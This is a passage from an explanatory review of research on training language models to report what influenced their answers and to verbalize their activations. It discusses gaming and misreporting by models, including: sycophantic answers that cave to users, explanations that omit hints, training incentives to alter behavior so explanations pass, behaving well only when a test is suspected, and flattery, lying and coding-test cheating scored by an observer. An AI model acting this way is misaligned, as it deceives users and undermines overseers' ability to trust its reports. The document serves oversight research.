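Both models learned to report the influence of an inserted opinion, but only Qwen did so just as well on new tasks. Learning to report the influence of random words hardly transferred to new tasks. Training on one kind of insertion also did little for the other, where no score exceeded 0.21. Qwen had already reached that score on random words without training.

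Cheah and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this on familiar tasks. But when they had to explain an answer, they still failed to mention the influence, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision.

Models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted. The researchers therefore checked whether the models had started copying the question into their explanations, and found no sign of it. The explanations did get shorter, especially those that left out the insertion, and a shorter explanation is less likely to mention the insertion by accident.

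Part of the measured gain may also come from models learning to repeat the exact word that changed their answer, rather than to explain the change better. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Qwen had to decide whether "A model is smilingly doing a shoot" followed from a description of a model posing as a soccer player. Inserting "smilingly" changed its answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the description did not mention smiling. This was a good explanation, but it earned no reward because the automatic check looked for forms of the inserted word and did not accept "smiling". A trained version earned the reward with almost the same explanation, which used "smilingly". Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that their check misses paraphrases.

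### Training the chain of thought to admit a hint

The largest gains come from Counterfactual Simulation Training, which Hase and Potts applied to the chain of thought of much larger models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. It rewards a chain of thought for its simulatability, that is, for helping a predictor guess the model's answer to a changed question. Each round of training has five steps:

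1. Make pairs of questions. One has a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors answer A, and the other is the same question without it.
2. Run the model on both, and save its chains of thought and answers.
3. Show the predictor the hinted question with the model's chain of thought and answer, and have it guess the model's answer to the question without the hint. A chain of thought that leads to a correct guess counts as faithful. The predictor also guesses once without seeing the chain of thought, for comparison.
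4. Give each unfaithful chain of thought to an untrained copy of the model, with instructions to rewrite it so that it states the hint's influence. Repeat up to ten times, until the predictor guesses correctly. Keep the unfaithful original as a bad example.
5. Train the model to make the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely.

Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the cost that step 5 reduces is

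$$L = -R \log p(\text{good}) - 0.4\, R \log\bigl(1 - p(\text{bad})\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model writes the given chain of thought and answer. The first term falls as the good example becomes more likely. The second is near zero when the bad example is unlikely and grows as that example becomes more likely. The weight $R$ takes its highest value, 5, when the chain of thought changes the predictor's guess from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

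In one test question, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten the donut their husband was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Without that remark, gpt-oss-120b answered yes. With the remark, it answered no. Before training, it explained this answer by saying that eating a donut is a minor matter. After training, it first said that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes. It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no, so a reader could see that it had given in to the user.

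Hase and Potts scored the results with a measure that combines two rates:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of other answers correctly cleared}}$$

If the predictor correctly identifies 80% of the answers that the hint influenced and 90% of those it didn't, the score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85$. A predictor that labeled every answer as influenced would score zero, because it would correctly identify none of the uninfluenced answers.

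Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points out of 100 on general-knowledge exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of those four, the predictor went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model also improved on kinds of hints and subjects that it had not seen in training. A smaller model trained on general exam questions improved from 25 to 72 points on medical ones.

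Asking for honesty helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described the whole test to Qwen3-235B, gained 11 points, while training gained 36. Rewriting was also important. Without it, reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach a score that the full method reached in two. It also did worse on new kinds of hint (67 against 81) and made the chains of thought about a third longer.

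Training helped much less with hints that argue against an answer, such as a hidden comment that marks an option as incorrect. These negative hints changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as ordinary hints did, in 18% of cases compared with 22%. But training raised the score for negative hints only from 53 to 57, while the score for ordinary hints rose from 34 to 72. After training on data that included negative hints, the model handled the training questions perfectly but still failed on new ones. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' known difficulty with negation.

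The gains nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the hints with more general changes. A language model wrote questions related to the original, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most, and the predictor had to guess the answers. Training improved its guesses by only about 2 points, and did not improve them on the general exam questions.

Another of their experiments helps to explain the difference. They moved the hint from the question the model was explaining to the changed question, for which the predictor had to guess the model's answer. The model now had to say how a hint would affect it without knowing which hint would appear. If it explained how it would treat a leaked answer key, but the changed question contained a professor's opinion, the explanation didn't help the predictor. With general changes, a model faces the same problem on a larger scale,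 because almost anything in the question could change.

### Causes that nobody planted

A person who asks a model why it wrote faulty code usually has no hint to point to. To get training data for such cases, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for surprising behavior in a model and then searches for its cause. Their example of Gemma misreading a function because of the names "max" and "min" came from this system. It works in four steps:

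1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 10 or 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit the model answers again, and another model counts how often the behavior still occurs.
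4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

The causes it finds can be hard to guess. Someone asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

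Each investigation yields two kinds of training data. The first is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming "max" and "min" would change how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues took the answers from the experiment. To leave out doubtful cases, they used "yes" only if the rate had moved by at least 50 points and "no" only if it had moved by at most 15. The "no" questions are not easy to spot, because the investigator had thought each of those edits promising enough to try.

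The second kind is an open-ended question, "Why did you do that?", with the investigator's full report as the reference answer. The researchers are less sure that this answer is correct, since a report can be partly wrong or miss a cause.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Opus carried out about 28,000 investigations of the smaller model, which cost about $26,000. The larger model investigated itself, so it could not have merely picked up a stronger model's insights.

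Training on the yes-or-no questions worked on every test. The hint test is the clearest case because the training data hadn't targeted hints. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers that agreed with a hint and asked whether the answer would change if the hint were gone. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time. Afterward, when the hint was the user's opinion about a moral dispute, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and in only 9% of those where it had not. On exam questions the rates were 83% and 53%, so it still raised many false alarms. Qwen3.5-397B almost never raised a false alarm, but it recognized only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential hints in exam questions.

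On new investigations, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. This is a large improvement over the untrained models, but asking the model still gives no better answer than asking a capable outsider. A different model trained on the same data also predicted equally well.

Training on open-ended explanations gave much weaker results. In the hint test, the researchers asked each model why it had given its answer, and counted a reply as correct if it blamed a hint that had changed the answer or didn't blame one that hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B improved from 59% to 68%, slightly ahead of Opus at 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It had learned to blame the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion mattered and 82% of the time when it didn't.

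For new investigations, Karvonen and colleagues measured simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps a predictor guess the model's answers. Five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, guessed the answers to the yes-or-no questions with and without the trained model's explanation. The explanations made the weak predictors more accurate and the strong ones less accurate. A strong predictor can already work out a good deal from the conversation, and the trained models' confident, specific claims were often wrong. Before training, the models' explanations made no difference to any predictor.

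Mayne and colleagues got better results from models without this training, perhaps because their cases were short lists of features, while the CHIVE cases were long conversations in which the model did something odd.

In all of these studies, training works well when the cause is already known and the model only has to say whether it mattered, but poorly when the model has to pick the cause out of everything in the input. CHIVE provides the cleanest comparison because the same investigations produced both kinds of training data. The open-ended score may understate what the models learned, since an explanation can be right about the main cause without giving a predictor enough to answer its particular question. In cases with one clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones. Karvonen and colleagues treat that result as preliminary because the same system produced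 both the training data and the test.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) focuses on questions about a specific suspicion, such as whether the assistant really ran the code it said it had run. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer is the same network, but it answers questions in the third person about the assistant, the role that talks to users. Its training rewards only accuracy, whereas the assistant's training rewards pleasing answers.

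The observer first learned from questions and answers about what the assistant does. A second stage used reinforcement learning, partly on CHIVE-style questions. The observer stated a probability $p$ that the assistant would show some behavior after an edit, and reruns showed how often it really did, a share $q$. The penalty was the squared difference:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - q)^2$$

If the observer predicts a 60% chance of the behavior and it occurs in 80% of the reruns, the penalty is 0.04. The observer minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual confidence.

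The tests covered misconduct such as flattering the user, lying, and cheating on coding tasks. The score is the probability that the observer rates a randomly chosen case of misconduct as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for the untrained assistant when asked the same questions and 0.828 for a more capable model that read the conversation.

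Most of this success came from the first stage, since training on its data alone gave a score of 0.904. The counterfactual questions helped mainly when the observer reasoned before answering. In that case, the second stage raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that also reasoned. The paper did not test answers to open questions, so it does not show whether this training fixes the weakness that CHIVE exposed.

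### When training changes the behavior

Training a model to explain its answers adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so the answers may change too. The record of what affects its answers may then go out of date, and the model would learn to describe an earlier version of itself. The model may also make its explanations true by changing its behavior. For example, a model that ignores professors' opinions might learn to write that it follows them. If it then starts to follow them, its explanations will pass the test even though the model has become worse.

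Hase and Potts encountered this incentive. The weight of 5 in their formula goes mostly to cases where a hint changed the answer, because a predictor gets those wrong without help. The model can therefore learn to follow hints more often if the weight is higher, and less often if it is lower. They chose 5 because it kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to most of the questions without hints, to keep those answers from changing.

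The comparison predictor, which never saw the chain of thought, would also have improved if the model's answers had become easier to guess. It did not improve in the hint experiments, so the gains there came from the chain of thought. With general changes, it improved on two of the four datasets, so even the 2-point gain came partly from answers that were easier to guess, rather than from better explanations.

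The one-word study has a more serious problem of this kind. After the larger model learned to name influential words, its accuracy fell from 82% to 60% on news headlines and from 81% to 65% on pairs of sentences. This happened even though Doi and colleagues mixed 10,000 examples from the models' original training into the new data so that the models wouldn't forget their other skills. They nevertheless report no significant drop in accuracy. The larger model was clearly answering many questions differently, and some of its explanations may have passed the test because its answers had become easier to flip.

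Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed a model's answers, and they never updated the record. They warn that their gains may partly reflect the model's decisions drifting toward the old record, but they did not measure how far the decisions moved.

The most direct study of the problem is by Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, and added a penalty for changes in its ordinary answers:

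$$\text{cost} = \text{error in explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in behavior}$$

The second term measures how much the trained model's probabilities for each possible answer differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This penalty reduced the drift but did not stop it, so the two models sometimes had different correct explanations. In those cases, Guo and colleagues looked at which explanation the trained model gave.

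Although the new model had learned only from the original model's behavior, its explanations usually described its own. When the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the new model's behavior 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral disputes and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. Further experiments suggested that the explanations in the training data have to agree with the new model's behavior about 70% of the time for it to describe its own behavior rather than the original's.

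The explanations also tracked changes in the model's answers caused by other training. In one experiment, the researchers simultaneously trained the model on warm, empathetic replies, which tends to make models agree with users more. The model's explanations shifted along with its answers, even though the new data contained no explanations. If this holds more widely, developers won't need to collect a new record after every change to a model. So far, the evidence comes from models that each learned to explain the effect of one kind of planted hint.

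Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty to a version of their yes-or-no training. The penalty did not make Qwen3-8B's predictions more accurate, but it kept the model's ordinary behavior almost unchanged, so a developer could add this training after all other training and barely change the product.

The observer project likewise trained its model to stay close to the original assistant's responses. The assistant kept its abilities, but asking it directly about its conduct unexpectedly worked better, scoring 0.892, up from 0.776, although the training had addressed only the observer. The assistant may have learned from the observer's training to report on itself, or its misconduct may have become easier to see. Because the two roles affect each other, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant,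 which might learn to behave in ways the observer fails to notice.

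## Whether a trained network draws on knowledge of itself

A model that correctly predicts how a hint affects its answers may be consulting its own workings, which no other model can do. Or it may have learned from its training examples how such a model tends to behave, for instance that it usually defers to professors, which an outsider could also learn. Researchers call the first kind of knowledge privileged access. They measure it by how much better the model explains its own behavior than another model does after training on the same data about that behavior.

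The distinction matters little in practice for hints, because anyone can remove the hint and rerun the model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations are most valuable where no such check exists. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, without mentioning that suspicion. Knowing how similar models usually behave would not settle whether that had happened.

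### A test first used on people

The standard test compares two models, here called A and B:

1. Record how model A behaves on a large set of inputs.
2. Fine-tune A to predict that behavior.
3. Fine-tune B on the same examples, so that it also learns to predict A.
4. Ask both models how A will behave on new inputs, and compare their accuracy.

If A does better, its advantage presumably comes from something the examples don't contain. If B does as well, A has shown only knowledge that an outsider could acquire. B should be at least as capable as A, since otherwise A might do better just because it learns better.

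Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, applied similar logic to people. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* from the top of a list and gave the show's popularity as its reason.

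Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's reports with the guesses of observers who had only a description of the situation. The observers named much the same causes as the people who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their behavior with everyday theories about what causes what. These explanations are right when the theory is right, but they are no more accurate than an observer's.

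*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that this comparison is confounded. One difficulty is that if the real cause of a choice is also the obvious one, a person who looks inward and an observer who guesses will agree. Likewise, when model B predicts model A as well as A predicts itself, A may still be using information about its own workings, but the test can't detect it.

Some of the mistakes that language models make about themselves look like those an outsider would make. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a small programming problem about nested parentheses and asked how likely its solution was to use one of Python's built-in functions. It estimated 92%, because the function "max" is the usual way to solve such a problem. That would have been a sensible guess about programmers in general, but the model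 used a built-in function in only one of five attempts.

### An advantage on short answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the test on questions about very short outputs. A model might see the sequence 1, 4, 6 and have to predict whether the next number it would give is even or odd. Other questions were about the second letter of its reply, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers asked about a property of the output because a model asked to predict the output itself could ignore the word "predict" and answer the original question.

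Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common response. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o had trained on the same number of examples about Llama and was generally more capable. Binder and colleagues ruled out the possibility that GPT-4o had seen too few examples.

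Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself: it works out internally what it would answer, then checks whether that answer is even or odd. Another model can't do this because its own answer may be different. They did not test whether this happens, but a second experiment is consistent with it. They changed the trained model's behavior by fine-tuning it on another model's responses, without giving it new information about itself. Its predictions shifted to match its new behavior.

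Self-simulation should get harder as the output gets longer, since the model has to work out the whole output without writing any of it down. The models struggled to predict properties of a story they would write, and even the third word of a reply. Karvonen and colleagues report that the models also showed no advantage in predicting the effect of hints, in a comparison that used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

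*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, but interprets this as possible without any explicit awareness of their own processing. On this interpretation, each model has an advantage because it uses its own learned abstractions both to act and to predict how it will act.

On other simple questions, the advantage disappears. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a grammar experiment by Song and colleagues. A model assigns every sentence a probability, which indicates how natural the sentence is according to that model. When models were asked whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In a later experiment, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues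 asked models about their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their choice of words is. The models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated other models' temperatures.

By contrast, ordinary explanations do seem to help more when they come from the model itself. Mayne and colleagues had models from other families explain the decisions from their simulatability test. These explanations helped the predictors less than the deciding model's own, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. For models that reason before answering, some of the advantage may come from having seen their own chain of thought, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way. However, the outside explainers had no training on the deciding model's behavior, so they lacked information that model B has in the standard test.

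### Asking for preferences that training put there

Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instead used fine-tuning to create the facts that models would have to report. The models learned to choose between options such as apartments according to randomly generated weights on each option's attributes. One model might learn to give natural light three times as much weight as quiet. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights.

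When Plunkett asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, they answered accurately. Further training on such questions made their answers more accurate, including about decisions for which nobody had trained the models to use particular weights.

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense, as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments apparently did. But an outsider could estimate the weights from a model's choices, for example by seeing it repeatedly take a bright, noisy apartment over a dark, quiet one. A comparison with a second model is also hard to interpret, because training model B to make the same choices as model A would give it the same preferences, and B could then report on A by reporting on itself. So the experiment shows that models can state a preference they learned only from examples, but leaves open whether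 they know more about it than a careful observer would.

### Explaining hints, patches and features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) present the broadest evidence for privileged access. They kept the target model fixed and trained explainers on three tasks, two of which concern the target's activations. One explainer was always a copy of the target.

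In the first task, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples. Without training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time.

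Self-simulation could account for much of that gap. To name the new answer, an explainer has to predict how Qwen would answer without the hint, including its mistakes. The copy of Qwen can do this by answering the question itself, but Llama has to learn where Qwen goes wrong. The same prediction helps an explainer determine whether removing the hint would change the answer at all, since it wouldn't if Qwen would have picked the hinted option anyway. On that part of the task alone, the copy of Qwen scored 87.0 out of 100 and Llama scored 70.5.

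The second task used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a network into another to see what it affects. Given "Paris is the capital of", Qwen continues with "France". The researchers took an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of", put it in the same place in the Paris run, and recorded whether the output changed, perhaps to "Italy". They repeated this at different words and groups of layers. The explainer had to predict the result of each patch. The copy of Qwen was exactly right in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%, compared with 5.0% for untrained Qwen.

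In the third task, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and explainers described its internal features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a recognizable kind of input. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word, and the explainer wrote a description.

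The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is another model's rating of how closely the descriptions of new features match reference descriptions. The second is for descriptions of whole activations, which combine many features and did not appear in training. A separate model read each description and predicted where in a text the activation would be strong, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the activation's actual strength.

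| Explainer | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a random translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
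| No explainer: reuse the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target's close relatives described its individual features as well as its own copy did. Their weights differ from the target's, so strictly speaking they can't be using the target's own workings. Li and colleagues propose that an explainer does well when its activations are similar to the target's, for example when it represents cities or verb tenses in roughly the same way, and no model is more similar to the target than its own copy.

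The results for the 70B model support this. It needs an extra layer to translate the target's activations into its own format. When this layer started out random, the 70B model did worse than Qwen. When the researchers first trained the layer to align the two models' activations, the score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The explainer's size mattered less than whether it could read the target's activations. Qwen's translation layer also started out random, so its low scores on this task may reflect that as much as a lack of self-knowledge. This objection doesn't apply to the hint task, where the explainer reads only ordinary text.

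Whatever its source, the advantage saves a lot of training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% of its final rating for single features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final rating, which was lower. Reference descriptions are expensive to produce, so the saving matters when labeling millions of features.

### No advantage with the same two models

Karvonen and colleagues used their CHIVE data to test whether a model learns to predict its own behavior better than another model does, and found no advantage. They used the same two models as in the hint task, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned from 23,944 yes-or-no questions about its own behavior and, in separate runs, from the same number about the other model's behavior. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself.

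Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models from three open families to predict their own behavior, and the models improved, including on some kinds of questions not in the training data. Comparisons between models did not consistently show that the improvement came from privileged access. Larger models can also get such questions wrong. In one example, a short misleading remark changed the answer of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to a simple arithmetic problem from 623 to 622 in at least nine of ten attempts. Both models predicted that the remark would make no difference.

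Nobody has established why these results conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues offer two conjectures. The first is that small changes in the setup can make privileged access appear or vanish. Binder and colleagues did not find it for hints with a different pair of models, which is some evidence for this conjecture.

Their second conjecture is that a broad task needs more training data. Both models must learn what the target generally does before the target can benefit from information about itself. With hints, the general pattern is simple and both models learn it quickly. The CHIVE questions cover many kinds of odd behavior, and about 24,000 examples may not have been enough for the models to learn the general pattern.

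The observer described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives the second conjecture less support than it first seems to. The first stage of its training used about 50,000 examples on varied subjects. The observer, which shares the assistant's weights, scored 0.907 at detecting misconduct, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But an untrained outside model that only read the conversations had scored 0.828. Learning about the assistant should not have left the trained models so far below the untrained one, so part of the observer's advantage probably comes from training that worked badly on the outside models. The paper also raises the question of whether the observer is introspecting or has just built a good model of the assistant's behavior.

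The pattern across these studies suggests a third conjecture, that a model has an advantage when it can simulate the answer in one step. It can do this for an even or odd number, or for one letter in a multiple-choice question. It can't silently rewrite a long reply to see whether an edit would have removed a mistake, so on the CHIVE questions it has to rely on general patterns, as an outsider does. This would reconcile the findings of Li and colleagues with those of Karvonen and colleagues, and explain why the models in *Looking Inward* failed on stories, but not why they also failed on hints.

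*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

### Introspective coupling

All of these tests compare a model with an outsider, but Guo and colleagues compared a model with itself before training. Training Qwen3-8B to explain itself also changed its behavior somewhat. Where the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations usually matched the new behavior, an effect Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling.

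With the penalty for changed behavior written out, the training cost for one explanation and one ordinary question with possible answers $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_{\text{new}}(\text{explanation}) + \lambda \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

If the old model chose A with probability 80% and B with 20%, and the new one chooses them with 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09. The sum is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, but values as small as 0.005 also produced coupling.

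This is a different kind of evidence for privileged access, because every explanation in the training data described the old behavior. If a model had only memorized those explanations, or learned general patterns from them, its own explanations would not be expected to match the new behavior better than the old where the two differ. The information about the new behavior must have come from the changed network.

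Alternatively, the new behavior may simply have been more regular, and so easier for anyone to predict. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the new model's behavior and on correct explanations of that behavior. This copy explained the new model correctly 78.5% of the time. The new model had never seen those explanations, yet it explained itself correctly about 88% of the time.

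They also taught a model arbitrary answers to invented questions, such as how a fictitious classification scheme labels a fictitious crystal. The model's training in explaining the effect of hints used only real exam questions, but it explained their effect on the invented questions correctly 90.5% of the time, and on new invented ones 79.8% of the time. Another model, which had the same explanation training but had not been taught the invented questions, could predict the first model's behavior no better than chance.

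The most direct look inside the network came from activation patching. The researchers chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied an activation from the run on one question into the run on the other, and measured how far the patch moved the output toward that of the first question:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

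Here $s$ is the score the network gives to a particular output. If that score is 2 before the patch, 6 after it and 10 in the run that supplied the activation, the shift is 0.5. For each layer and word position, they measured this shift both when the model answered the question and when it explained whether the hint mattered.

Patches that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation. Across all positions, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, which showed no coupling, and 0.20 in the original Qwen. The trained model therefore seems to use much of the same internal processing to answer and to explain. The results were less consistent for the answer the model would give without the hint. Patching in one direction moved both the answer and the explanation, but patching in the other direction did not, and Guo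 and colleagues can't explain why.

It is also unclear what produces coupling. The main hypothesis is that the explanations used in training must agree closely enough with the model's current behavior. To test this, the researchers rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share matched that behavior and the rest were deliberately wrong. When 70% or more were right, the model explained its own behavior better than the original model's. At 60% or less, its explanations no longer matched the behavior of either model. The model drifted from the original by about the same amount in all of these runs, so drift explains little of the difference between them.

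The 70% figure, however, depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. It comes from runs at five times the rate used in the main experiments. At the usual rate, the wrong explanations did little harm. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behavior, only 53% of which were correct for Qwen. The share of Qwen's explanations that matched its own behavior fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still matched its behavior better than that of Llama or the original Qwen.

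Two other results don't fit the hypothesis. Raising the learning rate further made the model drift far from the behavior in its training explanations. This should have weakened coupling, but the effect grew. A form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and adjusts the weights only through a small add-on, produced no coupling unless the add-on was fairly large, even though the model drifted less. Guo and colleagues report both as open problems.

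Coupling is still weak evidence about whether a model knows its reasons. Each model in the study learned about one kind of cue, and a correct explanation stated what the model would do without that cue. The model could work this out by silently responding as if the cue were absent, without knowing how the cue had influenced it.

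## Training networks to put their internal activations into words

A model may represent something that its behavior doesn't show, such as the possibility that someone is testing it. This should leave a trace in the model's activations. Researchers often look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect only one thing, chosen in advance. Since 2024, researchers have also had language models describe activations in ordinary sentences, and these descriptions can mention things that nobody thought to look for.

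### Feeding an activation to a model as if it were a word

A language model begins by turning each word of its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each later layer produces a list of the same length for each word, called an activation, so an activation from layer 20, for example, can take the place of an embedding. A researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", and replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The model then responds as if the activation were the message.

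*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) put a model's activations into words without any training. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B read a series of events in a text-based game. The researchers took its activation at the last mention of an object, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the same model which of two states the object was in. The model chose correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer. A probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

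A language model also tends to keep writing once it has started. If an activation contains only "Mount Everest", the model may add that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word $t_i$ of a description by how much the activation raised its probability:

$$\text{relevance}(t_i) = p(t_i \mid \text{activation, earlier words}) - p(t_i \mid \text{earlier words})$$

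Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without it, while "attraction" has 0.50 either way. Their scores are 0.59 and 0, so only "Everest" comes from the activation.

Training makes a large difference, because an ordinary model has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well explainers could answer questions about the gist and details of short texts from a single activation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained method SelfIE scored 12 out of 100, while two trained methods, Activation Oracles and LatentQA, scored 42 and 48.

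### Where the labels come from

Training an explainer this way requires activations with known contents, but nobody can label an activation by reading it. LatentQA solves this by controlling the target model's input. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the method, a commercial language model writes an instruction and a set of questions and answers about it. For example, the instruction might be to talk like a pirate, and a question might be about the assistant's tone. The target model processes the instruction, and the explainer learns to answer the questions from the target's activations alone.

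In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added two more sources of labels. They turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. They also trained the explainer to predict the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. Any text already contains the answers to that task, so the training data is practically unlimited. In total they used about a million examples.

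They then tested whether the explainers could uncover hidden information. One set of models, built from Gemma 2 9B, had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The explainers had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models, yet they named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. On a second test, with instructions hidden in encoded text, they scored 59% against 52%.

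These methods can learn only from facts that researchers already know how to label, and the wording of a question may suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift the scores of oracles they had trained by 10 points. Asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about making brand names easy to remember.

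### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input and one that restores it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. The method uses three copies of one language model:

- The **target** stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
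- The **verbalizer** receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to output the original activation.

If the reconstructor closely reproduces the activation, the description must contain information about it. This gives a training signal that doesn't require anyone to know what the activation means.

If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the model, it writes nonsense when it first receives an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next word. For example, when a snippet about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer learns to produce these notes from the target's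 activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the notes. The notes are guesses, because Claude sees the text but not the activation.

The two networks then train together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

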